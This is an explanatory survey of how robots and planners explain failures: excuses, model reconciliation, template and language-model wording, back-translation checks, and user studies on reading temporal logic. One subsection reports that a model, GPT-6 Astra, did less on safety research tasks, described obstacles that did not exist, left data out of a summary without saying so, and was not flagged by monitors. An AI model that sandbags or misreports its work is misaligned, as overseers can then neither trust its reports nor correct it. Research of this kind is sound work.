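- An excuse may not change a fact that could itself contribute to the goal, so "if I were already in room 1" is ruled out.
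- An excuse is acceptable if no part of it would be enough. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving either one would do.
- A good excuse goes back to the root of the problem. "If door 1 were unlocked" is unsatisfying, because the robot could unlock it with the right key.
- A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, where the designers set the cost of each kind of change.

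Tracing a problem back usually leads to something the robot cannot change. Here it leads in a circle, because each key is behind the door that the other key opens. To cover such cases, excuses on the circle also count as good under the definition.

An ordinary planner can find excuses if it is given extra actions that change the starting situation. It may use these only before its first normal action, and each carries a penalty high enough that the planner uses as few as possible. Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this on standard tasks from which they had deleted facts or objects. A quick search usually found an excuse within seconds, but a search for the one with the lowest total penalty often ran past the 30-minute limit.

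An excuse can point to a remedy, since somebody may be able to unlock the door. It is less helpful in the taxi example, because "if four passengers were allowed" identifies a rule the user can't change. The useful suggestion is to take two taxis, but that changes the user's goal, which excuses don't do. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) lets someone specify which changes are admissible, and its method looks for a minimal sequence of them that permits a plan with a desired property. But according to a survey by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, very few systems combine even two kinds of change, such as altering the facts and altering the goal, and most can't compare the benefits of one with those of another.

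Excuses also do not depend on who is listening. The robot would give the same excuse to someone who had just locked the door and to someone who had never seen the house.

### Correcting the person's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that takes into account what the person already believes. The software has two models of the task, its own and the person's, and it looks for the fewest corrections to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one available. The method explains plans that look odd to the person and does not cover cases where there is no plan.

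One of their examples is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person sees no reason for the tuck, because their model lacks three facts:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
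- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The first fact alone is enough to make the plan the best one in the person's model. But if the person later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate action for that, and the plan will look wrong again. The other two facts together form an explanation that will hold whatever the person learns later. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how to compute both kinds of explanation.

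In tests where the models differed in ten places, the shortest explanation needed two or three corrections for block-stacking tasks and one or two for rover tasks. In delivery tasks, where the models differed in five places, it needed four or five. The search slows down quickly as the models diverge. For the block tasks, it took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and up to 6,850 seconds (almost two hours) with ten. There may also be several shortest explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

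The taxi method applies the same idea to tasks without a plan. It corrects the person's model until the task is unsolvable there too.

The group then tested model reconciliation on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). The tests used a mock search and rescue in which a robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map and its commander outside has an old one. In one study, 22 students played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 students with no length limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. The 10 who had to be brief mostly marked the smallest sufficient set, as the algorithm does. Both groups were surer that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many students added comments of their own.

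In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested an explanation were right in the great majority of cases. The published results don't include the success rate without an explanation, so they can't show how much the explanations helped.

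The robot could also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that already looked best on the commander's map. These plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, which needed 2.5 corrections on average. Participants using the commander's map still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time.

### When nobody knows what the operator believes

In these studies the experimenters knew exactly what the commander believed because they had drawn the map. The 2017 paper likewise assumes that the software has the person's model in the same formal language as its own, but notes that in practice the software would have to learn that model. The paper also assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the software can. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive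 Robotics*, object that robots that help disabled people at home can't realistically be expected to have the person's model, since nobody will describe everything they believe to a machine.

One approach is to choose an explanation that works for many possible users. The taxi method does this by assuming only that the user expected the task to be possible, which means the user's version of the task must be solvable. It starts from the simplest version and finds facts that make it unsolvable. Since extra detail never makes a task easier, the same facts also make every more detailed version unsolvable, including the one the user has in mind. The drawback is that the explanation may include facts the user already knew.

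The guarantee covers missing facts but not every false belief. A user who thinks that children don't count towards the limit would learn nothing from hearing that the limit is two. The designers must also have included the relevant fact in the list. Tasks that involve time and quantities are harder, according to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), because there are many more ways to simplify them. The software might drop a quantity, relax a precondition or let an action take any length of time. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) addresses tasks that mix continuous quantities with discrete choices. It too breaks the task into subproblems, but no algorithm can determine for every such task whether a plan exists.

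Another approach is to let the operator ask questions. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that answers questions such as "Why is the task unsolvable?" and "How can I make it solvable?" The answers come from cores, which are sets of the user's goals that cannot all be met together, and from the smallest sets of goals the user could give up to make the task solvable. In a test, 131 people planned a parent's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 separate conflicts between those goals. Half chose questions from a fixed menu. The others could type their own, and a large language model translated the questions and answers.

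The two groups did almost equally well, with average scores of 20.5 and 20.8 out of 27, although the second group found the explanations more helpful. People in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions, so the language model also suggested some, and 62% of the second group's questions were ones it had suggested. A user who has never heard of the two-passenger rule won't think to ask about it, which is a weakness of relying on questions.

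The remaining reply is to estimate the person's beliefs from what they say. Besch and colleagues do this for a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. If the user asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", they evidently believe that there is such a cup and that the robot can grasp it. A language model picks out the object and the action, and the software checks the likely misunderstandings in turn:

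1. Is the object one that the robot knows about at all?
2. Can the robot in fact do this right now? If so, it tells the user that it can.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room?
4. Is a precondition of the action missing? If not, the software assumes that the robot has never learned the action.

The team tested parts of this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Many errors came from names in the robot's database. For example, it listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. Adding a small dictionary raised the 79% figure to 92%. One of the researchers and the language model that wrote the explanations graded them, and no user study has tested the system yet.

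The user can also dispute the robot's explanation, because the robot's model may be the one that is wrong. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that neither side is likely to start with a complete model, so a conversation should be able to correct both. This could catch errors in the robot's map, such as the doorway blocked by a bed. In the wheelchair system, if the robot says it can't put a mug in the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" The software then changes its record to "open" without checking whether the user is right.

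## How is a formal result put into words, and are the words true?

Some of the wheelchair robot's errors came from names. In one case, the language model took a kitchen cabinet for a bag. A sentence can misstate a correct analysis, and the risk is greater with cores, counterstrategies and mined assumptions, which start out as formulas. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the analysis found and contains nothing that contradicts it. A faithful explanation can still be false, for instance if the analysis used an outdated map.

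### From an order to a reply

One way to get a faithful sentence is to reuse words that the user has already typed. Raman and colleagues built the hospital robot's software around this idea, and Lignos and colleagues give a fuller account of it. For the order "Go to the lounge", the software works as follows:

1. A parser finds the grammatical structure of the sentence and adds the subject that an order leaves out, which here is the robot.
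2. The software looks up the verb in VerbNet, a database of verbs and the roles that go with them. Here it finds a command to go somewhere, with the lounge as the destination. "Carry", "lug" and "haul" all lead to one command, which has places for an object, a source and a destination.
3. Ready-made patterns turn the command into LTL. One visit is enough to obey this order, but a GR(1) goal has to come true again and again. The software therefore adds a proposition $m$, "the robot has visited the lounge", which becomes true on the first visit and stays true. With $r_L$ for "the robot is in the lounge", the result is $\neg m \,\land\, \mathbf{G}\,(\mathbf{X}\,m \leftrightarrow (m \lor \mathbf{X}\,r_L)) \,\land\, \mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,m$.
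4. The software records these steps in a generation tree. The typed sentence is at the top, the formulas are at the bottom, and short descriptions such as "Visit 'lounge'" are in between.
5. If no controller exists, the software finds a core, follows each formula in it back up the tree, and prints the description and the original sentence.

If a user orders the robot both to go to the kitchen and not to go there, the system replies that the sub-goal "Visit 'kitchen'" is impossible and identifies the two conflicting orders, without mentioning the proposition $m$. The descriptions in the middle of the tree are most useful when one order produces many formulas. For example, "Go to all patient rooms" has a branch for each room, so the system can name the room that causes the problem.

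The robot also uses the tree to answer "What are you doing?" In one example, it takes a detour to the kitchen because the user has banned it from the dining room. It answers, "I'm currently trying to 'visit kitchen'." This is true but doesn't explain the detour, which is probably what the user was asking about.

Conflict reports can also fail to explain why the orders conflict. In another example, the robot must start in the central hall, keep its camera on, avoid the lounge, and never use the camera in a restricted area. The halls are restricted and the lounge is not. The software correctly lists all four orders, but a reader may not see why the order to avoid the lounge matters. Without that order, the robot could move straight into the lounge and use its camera there. Lignos and colleagues explain this in their paper, but the software's reply omits it.

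The analysis also covers only one goal at a time. When the robot has to carry meals to six patient rooms without entering any public room, the software reports only that the robot can't deliver to room r1. A user might conclude that the other five patients will get their meals.

A link back to the user's sentence is reliable only if the system translated that sentence correctly. Lignos and colleagues tested the translation with 14 people, who directed a simulated robot through a building without being told how to phrase their orders. The team counted 526 of 559 commands (94.1%) as understood, but they judged this from the system's own responses, so a command that the system accepted but misread would also have counted. They did not test the conflict reports on users. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (2023) addresses mistranslation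 by having the robot and the user discuss an ambiguous instruction when no controller exists for it.

### Filling in a template

If a robot fails in the middle of a task, the reason may not correspond to anything the user typed. Engineers can prepare for this by writing sentence patterns in advance, as Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, did for a robot that follows scripts. The robot makes these checks in order, and each has its own type of failure:

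- Does the robot have a script for the action?
- Does the person have the authority to order it?
- Are the script's starting conditions true?
- Did each step of the script produce the expected result?

The software then fills a template with the goal, the action that failed and, in most versions, the reason. The version without a reason reads "I cannot prepare the product because I cannot weigh the product." The longest version adds that preparing something involves weighing it, and that the robot can't weigh this product because the scale is occupied. In a test with 100 people, those who heard no reason were worse at choosing the right remedy.

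Thielstrom and colleagues stress that these explanations report how the robot actually operates, and are not interpretations added afterwards. But the explanations can be only as detailed and accurate as the robot's checks. If the motors don't start, the robot detects that a step failed but not why. If it misidentifies a shadow as a box, the explanation "the scale is occupied" matches its internal state but is false. The test could not reveal such errors, because the team staged the robot's failures for the videos and added the spoken explanations later.

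### Choosing words the listener will understand

Templates also need names for the objects they mention. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) worked with a team of robots that assemble an IKEA table and ask a person for help when something goes wrong. The robots' tracking system identifies the parts only by number, so a template produces "Please hand me part 2", which is useless to someone who hasn't seen the list of parts.

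In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, they instead take a model built for understanding language and run it in reverse. The model scores how well a phrase fits an object or action, and it learned from 326 requests that people had written for videos of furniture assembly. Choosing the phrase with the best fit is not enough, since this favours short phrases. "The white leg" fits any white leg very well. The software therefore estimates how likely a listener is to pick the action that the robot wants, $a^*$, out of all the actions the words could mean. In simplified form,

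$$P(a^* \mid \text{words}) = \frac{\text{fit}(\text{words}, a^*)}{\sum_a \text{fit}(\text{words}, a)}.$$

Suppose the robot needs the white leg on the black table, and another white leg is on the floor. If "the white leg" scores 0.9 for both, the listener has a 50% chance of picking the right one. "The white leg that is on the black table" might score only 0.8 for the right leg but 0.1 for the other, which gives $0.8/0.9$, or 89%. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

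The team tested the wording online by asking people to match each request to one of five videos, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. People chose the right video 21% of the time for "Help me", 47% for the templates, 52% for the phrase with the best fit, 64% for the phrase chosen with the listener in mind, and 94% for requests written by people. Many of the errors came from prepositions. For example, people confused the leg "near" the black table with the leg "under" it.

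These requests don't explain what went wrong, but a system could use the same calculation to choose the words that identify objects in an explanation, for example to tell a driver which car is car C. Explanations often have to refer to the past too, and *Temporal Spatial Inverse Semantics for Robots Communicating with Humans* extends the method to phrases that identify an object by where it used to be. Both versions measure only whether the listener will understand, so if the robot is wrong about which leg it needs, a clear request will get it the wrong leg.

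### Drawing the obstacle on a map

A sentence is sometimes a poor way to show why a robot can't reach a place. Li, Siva and colleagues, in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, give the example of a robot in a clinic that must keep far enough from people not to overhear them or watch their treatment. The required distance is shorter in a busy corridor than in a private room, and longer around people who are talking. A user looking down a corridor that looks clear cannot see the zones the robot must avoid.

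The planner treats the privacy zones as obstacles, like walls, and searches for a route by sampling points on the map. At the same time, it tries to prove that no route exists. It sorts the sampled points by whether it can connect them to the goal, trains a classifier to find a boundary between the two groups, and turns the boundary into a polygon. If the polygon separates the robot from the goal and every edge lies inside walls or privacy zones, the robot cannot reach the goal.

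The software draws this polygon on the map. The picture is unusually faithful because the line the user sees is the proof itself, and anyone can check by eye that it lies between the robot and the goal. The remedy is less clear, because if the polygon crosses a person's privacy zone, moving that person may open a route, but there may be another barrier behind it. Identifying the people involved and naming them in a sentence was left to future work. The map also shows the user where those people are, which in a clinic may itself be private. The proof covers only the shape of the space, so it would not explain a failure caused by how the robot accelerates or steers.

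### One clause in three versions

The mined assumption about cars A, B and C has no typed sentence or template behind it, so somebody has to write the words from scratch. The clause quoted earlier is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((p_A = 4 \land p_B = 6 \land p_C = 1) \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{X}\,(p_B = 8 \land p_C = 5)\big).$$

On the two-lane grid, this puts car B directly ahead of car A, and car C in the other lane, one row behind A.

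A literal reading is "Whenever A is in square 4, B in square 6 and C in square 1, it will not happen that B is in square 8 and C in square 5 at the next step."

This version keeps the logic but loses the purpose, since it doesn't mention that A has to see B. On its own, it also sounds like a prediction about traffic rather than a condition that the guarantee depends on. Making the wording less clumsy can introduce an error. For example, "B and C will not be in squares 8 and 5" could mean that neither car will be in its square, but the clause rules out only B being in square 8 while C is in square 5.

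For an engineer, the result can be written as "The guarantee that A keeps B in view assumes that, from the starting positions, C does not move up two squares while B moves up one."

The sentence now states the purpose again and is clearly an assumption, but it omits the square numbers, which an engineer would need to program the monitor. Writing that A keeps B in view *only if* C holds back would be wrong, because C may move up and then give way.

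**A warning for a driver:** "The car coming up beside you may block your view of the car you are following."

The driver can understand the warning at a glance, but it leaves out the positions, the timing and the fact that an assumption has failed. The clause describes what C will not do, while the warning is for the moment when C has done it, so the warning isn't really a translation of the clause. It also needs information from outside the formula, because "car C" means nothing to the driver. The sensors or the map must also supply any direction, such as "on your right", because the grid has no left or right.

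### Leaving the wording to a language model

A language model can write all three versions in seconds, and recent systems use one for this kind of work. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes a simulated four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. One language model translates each order into an action, and a shield corrects the action if it would violate a safety rule. Another model explains the correction, using a prompt that contains the rule, the relevant sensor readings, the difference between the original and corrected actions, and some explanations written by people.

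In one example, a robot is ordered to "Gallop forward quickly", and the shield changes this to a trot at moderate speed. The explanation is that "the terrain is slippery and galloping at high speed could cause instability." The robot's rules ban galloping on slippery ground and limit its speed there, but neither rule includes a reason. The designers probably wrote them to prevent instability, but the formulas alone don't show this. A shield may also block an action that breaks no rule itself but would make a later violation unavoidable. To explain such a correction, the model would have to describe what could have happened next.

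The wheelchair robot study measured how often its explanations were accurate, but Rodríguez and Sánchez did not. They fed their explanations back to a language model that was planning the robot's route, which reduced the unsafe proposals it repeated from an average of 42 per robot type to 17. The explanations evidently helped the planner, but they were compared only with no feedback, so a bare "rejected: too fast" might have worked as well. The robot stayed safe either way, because the shield does not depend on the text.

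A simulator can check some of what a language model writes. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a model reads a requirement in STL and looks for a way to break it. For $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(speed \le 120)$, it wrote, "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed", and chose full throttle and no braking. The simulated car duly exceeded the limit within 20 seconds. The model also handled

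$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(rpm \le 3000) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(speed \le 35).$$

To break this requirement, the engine has to stay at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, while the car exceeds a speed of 35 in the first 4 seconds. The simulation confirms that the chosen inputs break the requirement, but it doesn't test the reason the model gives, which could still be wrong.

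Counterstrategies are harder to put into words because the environment's moves may depend on the robot's. When they do, the description needs an "if" for every choice the robot has. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* presents unconditional strategies, which were designed to remove as much of this dependence as possible. One advantage is that a fixed list of moves can be written as "first this happens, then that, and the robot breaks a rule whatever it does".

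### Translating the words back

One way to check whether a sentence is faithful is to translate it back into logic. A translator that has not seen the original formula $\varphi$ turns the sentence into a new formula $\psi$. A solver then looks for a sequence of steps that satisfies one formula but not the other, which means a sequence that satisfies

$$(\varphi \land \neg\psi) \lor (\neg\varphi \land \psi).$$

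If there is none, the two formulas are equivalent. If there is one, it shows exactly where the sentence and the formula differ.

This can catch small errors, as a rule written in the restricted English of Raman and Kress-Gazit's software shows. The rule "If you are sensing a person then do not r5" becomes the formula $\mathbf{G}\,(\mathbf{X}\,p \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg r_5)$, which refers only to the next step and so does not apply to the starting position. Most people would translate the sentence as $\mathbf{G}\,(p \rightarrow \neg r_5)$, which also covers the starting position. A solver would find the difference at once, because a robot that starts in r5 with a person present and then leaves violates the second formula but not the first. The robot starts in that position in the deadlock example from the section on conflicting requirements, so anyone who read the sentence literally would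 think that it had broken the rule before it moved.

The check would also catch an easy mistake in the engineer's sentence about the cars. Suppose the writer replaces "from the starting positions" with the general description "when B is just ahead of A and C is one row back in the other lane". This description fits four sets of positions on the grid, two for each lane A could be in, but the clause covers only one. The solver would find that the sentence implies the clause but not vice versa. A monitor built from the sentence could raise alarms in three situations that the clause doesn't cover.

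A sentence can pass this test and still mislead people. If the software that writes the sentence and the software that translates it back share a list of names in which B and C are swapped, the two errors cancel out. An ambiguous sentence may pass because the translator happens to choose the intended meaning, as could happen with the two versions of "Follow me". Translating the sentence several times with different translators might expose the ambiguity. The test also doesn't cover anything outside the formula, such as the claim that galloping could cause instability, or an error in the map.

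Other sentences fail the test but are still good. The driver's warning, for example, is not equivalent to the clause and shouldn't be. The right test for it is whether C could hide B from A at the next step once B is in square 8 and C is in square 5. According to the analysis, C could do so if A is in square 4 or 6, so "may block your view" is justified there. "Will block your view" would be false because C can still give way.

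### When a system explains its own failure

All these checks compare the words with something else, such as a formula, a core, a polygon or a shield's record of its corrections. When a language model reports on a task it has done, the report may not be based on any such analysis.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the company's model GPT-6 Astra sometimes described obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, compared with 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision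 to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

The Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, describes a case in which a researcher asked for a data export, and the model left out part of the data and decided not to mention this in its summary. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found these later models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

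These were coding agents, but a robot that runs on a language model could make the same kinds of false reports. If it reports that a door is locked, other software can check this against the door sensor and the log of what the robot tried. An omission is harder to catch, because the software has to compare the report with everything the robot was supposed to do.

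## Do people understand these explanations?

An explanation can accurately state what the analysis found and still be misread. The only way to know whether people understand it is to give it to them and see what they do. Several research groups have tested a related skill, reading the formal specifications that such explanations come from.

Papers on temporal logic often assume that people can interpret formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words such as "interpretable" or "explainable". They found 25 that made this claim. Three cited social science research to support it, and none tested it on anyone but the paper's own authors. The claim has some basis, since every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning, unlike the numbers inside a neural network.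 But a reader who knows what each symbol means may still not see what the whole formula permits.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with that field.

Each participant saw a map of a grid on which a blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Next to the map was a set of STL rules for the blue team. Participants had to consider every plan that obeys the rules and choose one of three answers:

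- The blue team always wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- Some plans obey the rules but lose.

As an invented example, suppose the rules are $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,flag \land \mathbf{F}_{[11,20]}\,home$. The blue player must reach the flag within 10 steps and be home at some point between steps 11 and 20. Many plans that obey these rules win, but the rules don't require the blue player to avoid a red player standing beside the shortest route, so the third answer is correct.

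Each participant judged 30 of 60 cases. A case showed the rules as a formula, as English text with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%. However, the correct answer in half of the cases was that the blue team always won, so a person who chose that answer every time would have averaged 50%, more than the typical participant.

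Neither the choice among the three formats nor the length of the rules significantly affected accuracy, although even the longest rule had only 49 symbols. Participants said afterwards that they preferred the English text, even though it did not make them significantly more accurate. Studies that ask only for ratings may therefore not show how well people understand an explanation. In *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, 17 students trained in a specification language for computer programs rated how well different specifications helped them understand the code. Their ratings of the paper's automatically written specifications did not differ significantly from their ratings of the reference ones, but this does not show that they could have used either kind to spot an error.

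The English text in the capture-the-flag experiment was a symbol-by-symbol translation, much like the literal version of the clause about cars A, B and C. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well people understand sentences rewritten for a particular reader, such as the warning for the driver.

### People approve bad rules

Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed the blue team a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed it to lose, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A winning plan exists in both kinds of case, so finding one doesn't show that the rules guarantee a win. The bias is dangerous because people check a system's rules to catch the ones that let it fail.

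Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. There were only 13 of them, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, asking engineers whether they are sure looks like a poor way to catch a bad specification.

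Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure directly to real work. The participants had only just learned the game, did not know how often the rules would be sound, and lost only a small bonus when they were wrong. An operator who has worked with one machine for years would know how it usually fails. On the other hand, the rules in the experiment were much shorter than those of most real robots, and the opponents stood still.

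### Drawing routes before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. They recruited 55 adults for a similar game, in which a robot must reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. For each of ten sets of rules, participants judged whether the robot would always win or could lose.

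One group only answered the question. Two other groups first had to draw routes on the map. They needed three winning routes that obeyed the rules to answer "always wins", or one losing route that obeyed the rules to answer "could lose". For one of these groups, a monitor rejected any route that broke the rules. The other group got no feedback, and 34% of the routes they drew broke the rules.

Overall accuracy was 65%, against 50% for guessing. It was 62% for people who simply answered, 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 67% for those who had the monitor. These differences were not significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Detecting the 5-point difference between the best and worst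 groups would have required about 140 people in each. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, so the 65% covers only those who kept trying.

The higher score doesn't mean these participants understood STL better than those in the first experiment, because the earlier group had three answers to choose from. The bias towards approval did not clearly recur, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rules were sound. Perhaps the bias depends on how the question is asked.

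The routes people drew show one way they go wrong. When the rules were sound, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them, but when the rules were faulty, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so. These people understood the rules well enough to follow them, found three ways to win, and concluded that the robot could not lose. Asking for three winning routes may have encouraged this mistake.

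One participant took the opposite approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to arrive in time. Controller synthesis similarly treats the environment as an opponent. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to search for such cases, or having software show them runs that only just satisfy the rules (in STL, runs with robustness close to zero). Software could have solved this whole task, because winning is exactly defined. A person is needed when the formula leaves out part of what they want, and seeing runs that barely satisfy it could help them notice what is missing.

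### "Until" and "always"

Other researchers have looked at which parts of a formula people misread. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their work after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though many in the audience knew some LTL. The researchers then ran four surveys over two years, three with students on a logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers.

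One misconception concerns an operator that has not come up so far. The formula $x\,\mathbf{U}\,y$, read "$x$ until $y$", means that $y$ is true at some step and $x$ is true at every step before that. In the survey, the symbols stood for coloured lights on a panel. Many people thought that

$$red\;\mathbf{U}\;green$$

would be satisfied if the red light stayed on forever and the green light never came on. In fact the formula requires green to come on eventually. Half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did 9 of the 11 who took part in the last survey and 2 of the researchers. Others believed that red has to go off when green comes on, which the formula does not require.

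The English word "until" may cause some of the misunderstanding. If a nurse tells the robot to wait in the corridor until the doctor comes, and the doctor never comes, most people would say that a robot still waiting there had obeyed, but its behavior would violate the formula. Software that prints the temporal operator as "until" would produce a sentence that matches the formula word for word, yet many readers would still misunderstand it.

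The other common misconception is to read "always" into a formula that doesn't contain it. The formula

$$red \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,red$$

says that if the red light is on at the first step, it is on three steps later. Some people took it as a rule for every step, which would be $\mathbf{G}\,(red \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}\,red)$. English invites this too, since "If you sense a person, stop" is normally a standing order.

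Overall, students misread 23% to 24% of the formulas they translated into English, and the researchers misread 15%. Translating English sentences into formulas was much harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers, so an operator who only reads explanations has the easier task. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the survey answers and found a pattern similar to the one in their own results. In one group, students were reliably right about runs that satisfied a formula but not about runs that violated it.

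The group later built an online tutor and found the same errors in a wider population. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report that 23.4% of 2,261 answers from about 254 users were wrong. The most common misconception was imagining or forgetting an "always", which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers. The tutor's own English may have caused some of the errors. For one formula it produces "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues admit is confusing. They have not yet reported a controlled test of whether the tutor improves people's understanding.

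### Structure and menus help

Two studies have had more encouraging results. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split a long formula into levels. Suppose a robot arm must place a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, then a heart. An ordinary formula puts everything side by side, with one part for moving each shape and further parts that say which shapes have to wait for which. In the hierarchical version, the top level is

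$$\mathbf{F}\,(\phi_1 \land \mathbf{F}\,(\phi_2 \land \mathbf{F}\,\phi_3)),$$

where $\phi_1$ stands for placing the circle, $\phi_2$ for the diamond and the star, and $\phi_3$ for the heart. The level below gives a short formula for each.

Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online who had studied science or engineering. Participants read eight formulas and chose which of four English descriptions matched each one. With hierarchical formulas, they were right 86.3% of the time and took 47 seconds per question, compared with 65.0% and 78 seconds with ordinary formulas.

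These figures leave out five people because Luo and Liu judged from their low accuracy that they did not understand temporal logic. Leaving them out raises both scores. If those five had done no better than guessing, the scores with them included would have been 74% and 57%, which is still a clear gap. A more serious problem is that the two formulas for each task were not equivalent, so part of the gap may come from differences in meaning rather than layout. The study also used only four tasks. Even so, the result supports the design of the hospital robot's software, which groups many formulas under short descriptions such as "Visit 'lounge'".

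*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people ask how a simulated self-driving car behaves on a motorway. The user picks conditions from menus, such as "starts in lane 1", "ends in lane 4" and "stays behind another car throughout". The software turns these into a temporal logic formula, which the user never sees, and plays video clips that match it.

Forty people, recruited online with no required background in logic, received about ten minutes of training. They then matched menu choices to clips or written descriptions, with four options for each question. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions, and on all six they did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. In about 90% of the errors, people either confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored the condition on the clip as a whole, which is the only part of the query about what happens between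 the start and the end. Some people therefore still had trouble with statements about time, even with menus in place of the difficult notation.

In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a hidden fault in a car. The car drove normally until it met a certain situation, then tried to hit other cars. Four of the eight students who could ask questions correctly identified the trigger, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. Four of those five had guessed the trigger at the start, but three of them later switched to a vaguer answer because the clips could not confirm the correct one. Amitai and colleagues note that 13 people are too few for statistical analysis.

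Other recent tools also try to spare people from reading formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that works out a formula by asking the user to accept or reject examples. The user might accept a run in which a robot picks up an object and then delivers it, and reject one in which the robot picks up twice before delivering. The method assumes that the user knows what the robot should do. A central problem in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) is that non-experts have difficulty checking formulas written by a language model. The paper proposes showing them the formula as a timeline, along with brief explanations that link each part of the requirement to a part of the formula. Since English text and decision trees did not help in the capture-the-flag experiment, these aids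 need testing on people too.

### One failure or every possible run

None of these experiments gave people a short reason for a failure and measured whether they then did the right thing. Participants in the two STL experiments had a much harder task, because to approve a set of rules, a person has to be sure that no run the rules allow will go wrong. To use an explanation such as "I can't follow you into the kitchen because you told me to avoid it", a person only has to recognise the two orders and decide which one to give up. People could fail the first task most of the time and still do well at the second, so the 45% and 65% figures do not show that explanations of single failures are useless.

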